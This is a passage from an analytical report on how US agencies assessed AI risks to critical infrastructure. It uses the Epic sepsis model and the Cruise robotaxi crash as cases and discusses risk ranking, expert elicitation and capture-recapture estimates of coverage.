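A statement can pass both tests and still be false. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but is one more thing that could be wrong. So the reader should also check whether anyone in the sector uses the kind of system described, and whether anyone has seen the failure happen or reproduced it in a test. Health and transport each had at least one failure that met these conditions before the assessments were due in January 2024.

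### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the patient's organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

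Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

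The sepsis alert went off in 6,971 hospital stays and caught 843 cases, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics in only 183 of those cases, so the alert might have helped about one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

A standard measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan researchers found 63%.

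Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the difference on how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and did little to help with the cases they were about to miss. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

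Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. But hospitals had bought the model to warn them of sepsis before their doctors noticed it, and by that standard it did badly.

Later research found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. On the same measure, published tests of the model have ranged from 47% to 83%, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes. A score of 47% is slightly worse than guessing.

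Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It scored 82% to 92% and beat the first version at every site. When they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so false alarms were still common.

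The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's cut-off score could therefore miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The researchers recommended that each hospital test the model on its own patients and suppress repeated alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

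### A robotaxi that drove off with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, four weeks before President Biden signed the order, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and the other from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

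- **7.9 seconds before:** The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal. The car predicted that she would leave its lane in time and kept accelerating.
- **4.8 seconds before:** The car's own predictions showed that she and a Nissan in the next lane might collide, but the software did not consider that possibility.
- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan, which had a human driver, hit her. About a second later, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably.
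- **0.78 seconds before:** She entered the robotaxi's lane. It could have avoided her completely by braking at once, but it sped up slightly and did not send a braking command for another half a second.
- **Impact:** The front bumper hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. The software recorded a side impact, and the left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The car stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath.
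- **8.8 seconds after:** The car came to rest. It had slowed down because a wheel was slipping against her body, and might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The side-impact error mattered because Cruise had programmed the car to choose its response partly by where a collision occurred. In many cases it would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that two other errors contributed. The car failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about its own location. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

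Exponent also concluded that the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That gives too favourable an impression, since the car lost track of the pedestrian about two seconds before hitting her.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so an engineer looking only for a broken part might have found nothing to fix. But the car's behaviour fits all four of Leveson's kinds of unsafe command.

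| Kind of unsafe command | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | It did not ask remote staff for help before it moved off |
| Given, and harmful | It pulled over with a person underneath |
| Wrong time or order | It sent the braking command half a second too late to avoid her |
| Too short or too long | It stood still for only a twentieth of a second, then kept moving for five seconds after a wheel began to spin against her |

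Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars on 7 November. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the collision detection subsystem might make the car pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground, and that this could make injuries worse. The remedy was a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The fields for the cause and for any warning sign contain only "NR" ("not reported"). The recall did not cover the late braking, which would need a different fix.

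Cruise filed the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is part of the Department of Transportation. So a department responsible for the transport assessment had a nearly complete description of a failure mode on file eight days into the 90-day period. Cruise also estimated how often a similar collision might happen, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Exponent's fuller account of the causes came out only four days before the deadline, too late to be much use for the assessment.

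California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash, according to Cruise's own statement. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

### Both failures in the engineers' form

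| Part | Sepsis alert | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Epic's sepsis model, first version | Cruise's collision detection subsystem |
| Function | Warn staff before they notice sepsis themselves | Recognise a collision and choose whether to stop or pull over |
| Way of failing | Gives low scores to many patients with sepsis and high scores to many without it | Treats running over a person as a side impact and pulls over |
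| Cause | Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and by when clinicians acted | The car's own body hides a person close to the bumper from its laser sensors |
| Effect | Two-thirds of cases get no alert, and staff spend time on false alarms | The car drags the person and makes the injuries worse |
| Means of detection | The hospital compares scores with later diagnoses, leaving out scores from after treatment began | Wheel slip, the side camera, and remote staff watching the video |
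| Safeguard | Test on the hospital's own patients before use, and suppress repeated alerts | Stay still after a collision until a person has checked around and under the car |

Neither failure closed a hospital or a road network, so an agency could argue that they don't belong in an assessment of critical infrastructure. The argument is stronger for the robotaxi, since 950 cars are a tiny part of American transport. The sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals, and a fault in it could affect patients in all of them at once. Both cases show that people outside a company can obtain a lot of detail about a failure without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

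### Scoring the published statements

The table below applies the tests to seven statements from public documents, all shortened. The Department of Energy's two come from its summary, the two from DHS are CISA's descriptions of its risk categories, as GAO reproduces them, and the other three come from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's report on cybersecurity. A part counts if the statement or the text around it gives that part clearly enough to rule something out, so "malfunction" does not count as a way of failing.

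| Statement | Parts given, out of seven | Where else is it true? | What would an operator do differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals blocked by large banks' fraud models will move on to small banks, which have too little data to train good ones (Treasury) | 6: all but detection | In few other sectors | Join a scheme for sharing fraud data |
| An attacker alters the training data of a model that looks for wear in oil and gas equipment, so it never reports that anything needs maintenance (Energy) | 4: component, function, way of failing, cause | In sectors with similar machinery, such as rail and water | Inspect some equipment by hand and compare the results |
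| Fraudsters use AI to imitate the voice, video or typing patterns that banks use to verify customers (Treasury) | 4: component, function, way of failing, cause | Wherever companies verify customers remotely | Stop accepting a voice or video call as sufficient proof |
| AI that predicts unexpected events, such as extreme weather, can be inaccurate (Energy) | 2: function, way of failing | Almost everywhere | Nothing definite |
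| Attackers corrupt training data or a model to impair it or get the output they want (Treasury) | 2: way of failing, cause | Everywhere | Nothing definite |
| Attackers use AI to trick people into revealing sensitive information (DHS) | 2: way of failing, cause | Everywhere | Little beyond existing staff training |
| Deficiencies in how people plan or run AI cause malfunctions that harm infrastructure (DHS) | 0 | Everywhere | Nothing |

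Another reader might score some of these statements a point higher or lower, but they would probably still find a gap between the top three and the rest. The selection covers a range of quality, so it does not show what share of a typical document is vague. None of the statements comes directly from a confidential assessment.

CISA wrote its descriptions as headings for agencies to fill in, so it would be unfair to call them failed risk statements, but they are a useful baseline. If an assessment's entries score no better than the headings, the agency has added nothing to the template.

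The statement about tricking people applies to every sector, but the danger is real. Most of the financial firms' representatives told the Treasury that successful attacks so far had mainly been of this kind. A statement that fails the substitution test contains no knowledge specific to its sector, but the risk it describes can still be serious. An agency could describe such a risk once for all sectors and use the space in its own assessment for something else.

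Even the wear detector example doesn't explain how the attacker would reach the training data. This matters because the company should check the contractor if one supplies the data, but protect the sensors if the data come from sensors at the site. The example also doesn't state the effect, which is that a worn part stays in service until it leaks or breaks.

The Treasury's general statement about corrupted training data has the same gap and several others. A version with all seven parts might read:

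> A bank retrains its card-fraud model every month, and labels a purchase as genuine if the cardholder has not disputed it within 30 days. Criminals with stolen card numbers make thousands of very small purchases at an online shop they control, and most cardholders don't notice. The next version of the model gives the shop a low risk score, and approves large purchases there with the same cards. To detect this, the bank compares the old and new versions before switching, and investigates any shop whose risk score has dropped sharply. As a safeguard, it trains the model only on purchases from shops at least six months old.

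The details are invented, but a bank could check this statement against its own systems. Its staff could look up how they label purchases and might find that the risk is absent because they wait much longer than 30 days before doing so. They could also add fake small purchases to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see whether it lets large ones through.

### Should a sector-wide document stay general?

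An overview of a whole sector can reasonably be general. An official might argue that it has to be, because companies use different equipment, the government can't inspect it all, and any list of particular failures will be incomplete and soon out of date. Someone deciding whether hospitals or dams need attention first does not need to know about laser sensors near a bumper.

The objection fails once the document recommends safeguards, because a safeguard has to work against a particular failure. The agencies suggested, among other things, having people monitor automated processes. Both the sepsis alert and the robotaxi already had human monitoring. Clinicians received the sepsis alerts, but about seven out of eight were false. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. An assessment that listed human monitoring as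 the safeguard would have looked complete in both cases without making the patients or the pedestrian any safer. The safeguards needed were ones that reduced false alerts and made the car wait before pulling over.

GAO describes one sector assessment that listed safeguards against attacks using AI without linking them to the risks it had specified. A company reading such a list can't tell which safeguards it needs and which it can skip because it doesn't have the system at risk.

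An assessment can also be specific without naming every hospital or plant. The finding that Epic's model did worse where patients were sicker applies to the whole sector, and any hospital can tell whether it fits the description. A specific statement can be short. NHTSA's recall letter covers the Cruise defect, its consequence and the remedy in about 80 words. At that length, twenty failure modes would fit on three or four pages.

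In its revised template of August 2024, CISA asked agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and to match safeguards to particular uses of AI.

In some sectors, officials may have been unable to find out which AI systems companies were using. They could then have written, for example, that they didn't know whether any water company let software set chlorine doses without a fixed limit, and named the industry body most likely to know. That would have given DHS a question to ask, which would have been more useful than a sentence about malfunctions.

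## Are the risks ranked by likelihood and harm?

A sector can have dozens of real failure modes, and no department can afford to prevent them all. If a list doesn't rank them, officials may start with the most frightening risk, the cheapest to fix or the first on the page. Only one of the 17 sector assessments stated how likely its risks were, so readers of the other 16 had at most half of what they needed to rank them. A ranking can also be wrong, so it matters how the authors arrived at it.

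### Expected loss

*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring and regulating AI risk, builds on the federal AI risk framework's definition of risk and measures AI risk as expected harm. For a single failure, the calculation is:

expected loss per year = probability of the failure in a year × harm if it happens

The figures below are for an invented water company. They assume that each safeguard would remove its risk completely.

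| Failure | Chance per year | Harm | Expected loss per year | Yearly cost of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software overdoses the water with chlorine | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff pay a false invoice after an AI-written email | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| An attacker corrupts the model that predicts burst pipes | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Each dollar spent on the chlorine safeguard prevents $20 of expected loss, compared with $5 for the false invoice and 40 cents for the pipe model, so the company should leave the pipe model unprotected. If it knew only the harms, it would rank the pipe model second and might well pay to protect it.

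Two risks with the same expected loss can need different treatment. A 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, but a company can absorb the first loss and may not survive the second. An assessment should therefore state likelihood and harm separately, as well as their product.

### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of harm along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour. For example, a matrix might split likelihood at 20% a year and have a single band for harms between $10 million and $100 million.

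| Risk | Chance per year | Likelihood band | Harm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | Lower | $95 million | $18.05 million |
| B | 21% | Higher | $11 million | $2.31 million |

The matrix puts both harms in the same band, so it ranks B first because B is slightly more likely. But A's expected loss is almost eight times B's. An official who followed the matrix would deal with the wrong risk first, even though every estimate behind it was correct.

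Organisations use matrices in areas such as terrorism, road building and climate change, and national and international standards have encouraged this. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. If the lower likelihood band in the example starts at 1%, the cell containing A covers expected losses from $100,000 to $20 million.

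A risk matrix can do worse than chance if the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones, as they often are. For example, a simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and harm at $50 million. It rates a risk as low if both are below those values, and as medium if only one is above.

| Risk | Chance per year | Harm | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
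| D | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| E | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The matrix ranks C and E above D, and both rankings are wrong. A coin toss would get each comparison right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's proof for general readers, calls the possibility of such errors seriously counter-intuitive.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who used data from a real public health problem to examine Cox's concern, accept that a matrix can still help people discuss risks and tell high ones from low ones. Readers should look for the estimates behind the matrix. If the assessors estimated likelihood as a percentage and harm in dollars, anyone can multiply the two to check the ranking, which isn't possible with only "medium" and "high" ratings.

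### Attackers who choose their targets

Security analysts often split likelihood into two parts:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Cox objects that multiplying the three can produce bad advice because they are often connected.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hospital chain's scheduling software has a certain flaw, and a 20% chance that criminals attack it this year. A successful attack would cost $50 million. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $2 million. But if the criminals can probe the software first and attack only when they find the flaw, every attack succeeds. The chance of a loss is then 20%, and the expected loss is $10 million. Under the formula, a software fault with an expected loss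 of $5 million would rank above the attack, when it should rank below it.

Attackers also respond to defences. If the hospital chain fixes the flaw, the criminals may turn to another chain, much as the Treasury expected fraudsters to move from large banks to small ones. A fixed estimate of the threat to the second chain would then be too low. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do.

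These objections apply to two of CISA's three categories, attacks using AI and attacks on AI systems. They apply much less to failures without an attacker, such as a forecasting model that gradually becomes less accurate, so simply multiplying likelihood by harm is safer for those.

### The 2010 review of DHS's methods

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) criticized DHS's risk analysis in detail 13 years before the department wrote the AI template. Congress had requested the review, and a committee of outside experts carried it out. The committee examined six of the department's models and processes, which covered natural hazards, infrastructure protection, homeland security grants, terrorism in general, biological terrorism and the department's overall system for managing risk.

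The committee thought DHS was right to analyse risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but often wrong to multiply the three together. It judged the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because DHS had extensive data and had checked the models against real events. It found none of the other methods good enough to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. It advised placing "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses.

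Some of the numbers were far more precise than the evidence behind them. In one method, experts scored fences, gates and other security measures at a group of sites, and DHS averaged the scores into an index with four significant figures. The National Research Council describes a demonstration with made-up data for central Chicago, where improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78. The presenters claimed "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability", but that figure is the percentage by which the index rose, and the committee couldn't tell whether it meant fewer deaths, smaller losses or something else. If the scores could be off by 20% either way, the true values might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after.

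In other cases, part of the formula was effectively missing, so likelihood had little effect on the rankings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant for its grants because it lacked the staff to assess them individually and Congress's timetable was too tight. It then gave threat a weight of only 10% or 20%, so the formula mostly measured population. A programme for chemical plants sorted about 6,400 sites into four tiers of risk that seemed to depend almost entirely on how many people an accident or attack could hurt.

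The committee recommended more sophisticated models for some purposes, such as game theory for attackers who adapt and network models for how a disruption spreads through infrastructure. But it criticised DHS for assuming that complex quantitative models were always best, and noted that scenarios and written descriptions can also inform decisions. It advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk.

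The review is too old to show how DHS worked in 2023, but it is a good reason not to assume that more numbers would have improved the sector assessments.

### Can anyone estimate likelihood for a new technology?

GAO treated likelihood as essential, but CISA officials said historical data on AI was lacking and thought this might continue. CISA's revised template invited agencies to use percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

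CISA had a point, because someone estimating floods may have 50 to 100 years of river records, whereas few hospitals had used a chatbot for even two years by January 2024. Old records also become less useful when companies replace their AI systems every few months. Even AI developers have made limited progress in estimating likelihood. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives examples of numbers in their safety policies, such as a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack or $1 billion in damage, but none of these is a likelihood.

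The argument is weaker for older kinds of AI. A utility that has used a model for years to forecast demand can compare thousands of forecasts with actual demand.

A department that leaves likelihood out of its risk assessment still has to judge it when deciding which safeguards to buy. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $20 million loss. It is worth buying only if the chance of that loss is above 5% a year, so whether the department buys it or refuses, it is acting as if it has judged the chance against that threshold. Officials who can't give a precise probability may still be able to say whether it is above 5%, and why.

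GAO was right that a useful assessment needs likelihoods, but as CISA pointed out, records alone were not enough to estimate them for much of the technology. Agencies had several ways to deal with this.

### Estimating with little data

The simplest way to rank risks when their likelihood is uncertain is to give a range for each. A 2% to 20% chance of losing $100 million gives an expected loss of $2 million to $20 million. A 0.1% to 1% chance of losing $50 million gives $50,000 to $500,000, so the first risk ranks higher wherever the true values fall within the ranges. A third risk, with a 5% to 50% chance of losing $10 million, has an expected loss of $500,000 to $5 million. This overlaps with the range for the first risk, so the order of those two can't be settled from the ranges alone. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more, is not uncommon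 in mature fields, so a tenfold range for AI in 2024 would have been reasonable.

An agency can also state the likelihood of a failure on the condition that a company uses the system:

probability of failure = probability that the company uses the system × probability of failure if it does

This separates not knowing how widely a system is used from not knowing how often it fails. Health officials in January 2024 might not have known how many hospitals relied on Epic's sepsis model, but the University of Michigan had already published how many cases it missed there. A hospital knows whether it has the model, so it needs only the probability that the model fails. DHS would still need to know how many hospitals use it to decide whether hospitals should get money before dams. A survey could provide that number later without anyone redoing the rest of the assessment.

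If there are no records, an agency can use a structured procedure to get estimates from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator already does this for power plants. In one common procedure, each expert works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and each make a second estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates. Working alone at first makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to sway the group.

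The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test of the experts themselves, using calibration questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. If an expert answers ten such questions with ranges they are 90% sure of, about nine should contain the right answer. An expert with accurate ranges would get four or fewer right only about once in 6,800 tries, so someone who does that badly is almost certainly overconfident. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and reasonably narrow, and little or none to the rest.

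For health, a calibration question might be what share of a hospital's sepsis alerts turned out to be correct. Good questions are harder to find for systems nobody has used yet, and an expert who does well on past alerts may do badly on future cyberattacks. The process is also slow. An agency could hardly have done it for forty risks in 90 days, but it might have managed the three or four it considered most serious.

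An agency can run a stress test without estimating how likely a failure is. It describes the failure and works out whether the sector could cope. For example, a grid operator could assume that its model underestimates demand by 10% on the coldest morning of the year, and check whether it has enough spare power stations. DHS did something similar for pandemic flu in 2007, when analysts estimated how many workers would be absent from power, water, banking and other services in each of seven scenarios. They did not combine the results into a single measure of risk.

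Stress tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they can't show which to fix first if the sector fails several tests. They still require some judgment of likelihood, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to test. Of these approaches, a conditional likelihood given as a range would probably have suited the January 2024 assessments best, with stress tests used where nobody could defend even a wide range.

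### Numbers invented for the auditor

An agency that loses credit for omitting likelihood can quickly raise its score by writing "medium" or "15%" beside every risk. Its next assessment would then look better to an auditor but be more dangerous to use, because readers may trust an invented figure when they would have noticed a missing one.

Estimates are still worth asking for, but an auditor could ask for a range and a sentence on where it came from, and give full credit for an entry such as "between 1% and 30% a year, based on the views of four plant engineers, with no recorded cases". An agency could still make up such an entry, but an auditor could ask to speak to the engineers.

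A reader without an auditor's access can look for signs of guesswork, such as identical likelihoods for very different risks, figures with decimal places but no data behind them, or a rating of "medium" for every risk.

### What recent AI risk models can estimate

Since 2025, researchers have tried to put numbers on some of the risks that the agencies described in words. The most detailed work is on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, two of which involve sabotage of critical infrastructure such as power and water plants.

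Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies without help from AI, the researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success, and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

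The 6.4% chance of a successful attack comes from multiplying the probabilities of its nine steps, from breaking in (60%) to locking the victim's files (80%). Small errors in these probabilities compound. If every step were a tenth less likely than assumed, the chance of success would fall to about 2.5% and the yearly damage to about $40 million.

The researchers then asked how AI would change these quantities, using scores on two tests of hacking ability as a guide to what AI systems could do. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

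With the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of the yearly damage from the ransomware attacks ran from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage by much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases over ten times as much. Nobody tested the human experts on questions with known answers. The researchers checked whether those who disagreed with the group were also less confident, but the whole group could still have been wrong.

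Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI makes easiest. A power company could use that to choose a safeguard even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also lists finding such bottlenecks as a use of the method. But the models leave out improvements in defence, so they may overstate the danger to companies that adapt quickly.

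Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to propose common safety limits for AI companies. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Their figures for how attacks succeed and how AI changes them are their own illustrative assumptions. They gave no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support one, which is more useful to a reader than a guess.

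A third project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a much wider range of dangers, asking 272 experts about 24 AI risks over five years. The experts named finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors. They estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions.

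| Estimate | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage from one kind of ransomware attack with AI (Murray and colleagues) | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | About 200 |
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI (Anterola and colleagues) | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 10 |
| Chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years (Saeri and colleagues) | 16.9% to 26.4% | About 1.6 |

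The last range is probably the least certain, although it looks the most certain. It describes the experts' average opinion, so it narrows as more experts take part, even if they are all wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated to how often such events happen. The ransomware range is wide partly because it includes each expert's uncertainty about every quantity.

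None of these projects could have helped the agencies in January 2024, and a waterworks couldn't use any of them to estimate how likely its software is to overdose the water supply. But they show that researchers can publish estimates of new AI risks along with the inputs, so that others can find the step they disagree with.

### Questions to ask of a stated likelihood

- **What exactly is the event, and over what period?** If each of 5,000 plants has an independent 0.1% chance of a failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure in the sector is over 99%. An honest writer could call the same risk rare or nearly certain. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about harm from one conversation with an AI system and harm from all its conversations in a year.
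- **What does it assume?** The figure may apply only to companies that use the system, or only if staff follow a safeguard that is still on paper.
- **Where did it come from?** It could be based on incident records, tests, expert judgement or somebody's need to fill a box. If experts supplied it, the reader should find out how many there were, whether they answered separately first, and how they did on questions with known answers.
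- **What does the range measure?** It may describe the possible values of the risk itself, or only the average opinion of a panel.
- **Did the authors use the top, middle or bottom of the range?** A cautious regulator may prefer the top and a company that wants fewer rules the bottom. Either choice can be reasonable, but a ranking that uses the top for one risk and the bottom for another is meaningless.
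- **Would the order change if the estimate were wrong?** If a risk stays first at both ends of its range, the department can act now. If it drops to tenth, better information may be worth more than another safeguard.
- **What would make the authors revise it?** An estimate of one failure a year across a sector is in trouble after five years without any, provided that somebody has been counting.

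## What did the assessments leave out?

An assessment can describe real failure modes and rank them sensibly, yet miss the one that causes the next disaster. Readers can look for gaps by comparing the assessment with other people's lists of risks, or with failures that happened after the agency finished it. Both comparisons require the assessment's text, so the verdicts here apply only to what the government has published, mainly the Department of Energy's summary, the Treasury's cybersecurity report and the DHS guidelines. A danger missing from those documents may still appear in a confidential assessment.

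A risk that nobody listed may still be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses in an AI system. Testers often miss faults, particularly if they have limited access or resources. The agencies had 90 days and struggled to find out which AI systems companies were using.

### Estimating how much is missing

An assessment's coverage is the share of the failure modes knowable at the time that it named. Nobody has a complete list of those failure modes, so evaluators have to estimate coverage.

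Biologists have the same problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more a few days later. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. Software engineers adopted this method, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and a fault that two of them find counts as recaptured.

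For two lists, the usual formula is:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of entries they share, and *N* is the estimated total. The added 1s correct a bias that appears when the numbers are small.

Suppose an agency lists 20 failure modes for AI in the water sector and outside engineers list 15, with 6 on both lists. The estimated total is 21 × 16 ÷ 7 − 1 = 47. The two lists contain 29 different failure modes between them, so about 18 are on neither. The agency found 20 of the estimated 47, or about 43%.

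A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer. The agency found 6 of the 15 failure modes on the engineers' list, or 40%. If that list is a fair sample of everything that could go wrong, the agency probably found about 40% of the rest too.

This makes the measure hard to cheat. If the agency pads its list with ten imaginary risks, *a* rises to 30 and the estimated total to about 70, but coverage stays at 43%. Five imaginary risks on the engineers' list would do more damage, raising the estimated total to 62 and cutting the agency's coverage to 32%, although its work is no worse. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions a similar problem in wildlife surveys that identify animals by their genes, where laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. A reader should therefore check that the entries on the engineers' list are real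 failure modes before counting them.

With lists this short, the estimate is also very uncertain. The standard formula for its variance is:

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

In the example the variance is 108, so the standard deviation is about 10 and a 95% range for the total runs from about 27 to 67. The total can't be below the 29 failure modes already found, so the agency's coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 69%.

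The result also depends on what counts as a match. If a reader decides that one of the six shared entries describes two different failures, the estimated total rises to 55 and coverage falls to 36%. Matches are often hard to judge. "Attackers corrupt training data" could match the energy department's wear detector example, or it could be too vague to match anything.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how much bad matching can affect an estimate. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs, in tests where he knew the true number. In one environment, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time when he matched records by an exact identifier, but only 40% of the time when he matched them by what the action had done. Risk statements have no identifiers, so a reader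 always has to match them by meaning.

### How a shared template inflates the score

Capture-recapture works only if the agency is no more likely to list a failure mode the outsiders listed than one they missed. This condition fails if both groups drew on the same source.

Suppose the outside engineers add seven risks from CISA's guide to their list, and the agency had already copied the same seven into its assessment. The engineers' list grows to 22 and the overlap to 13, but nobody has found a new risk. Even so, the estimated total drops to about 34, and the agency's coverage appears to rise from 43% to 60%. The estimated number of risks on neither list falls from 18 to about 5.

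*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same error in estimates of how many people use hard drugs. Researchers compare lists of people in treatment, people arrested for drug possession and people on probation. But the criminal justice system refers some of the people on the arrest and probation lists to treatment, and their presence on the treatment list then gives no information about how many people are on none of the lists. The paper calls such people "precaptured". In the water example, deleting the seven copied risks from the engineers' list corrects the error and returns the estimate to 47. A reader can do this only if both lists show where their entries came from.

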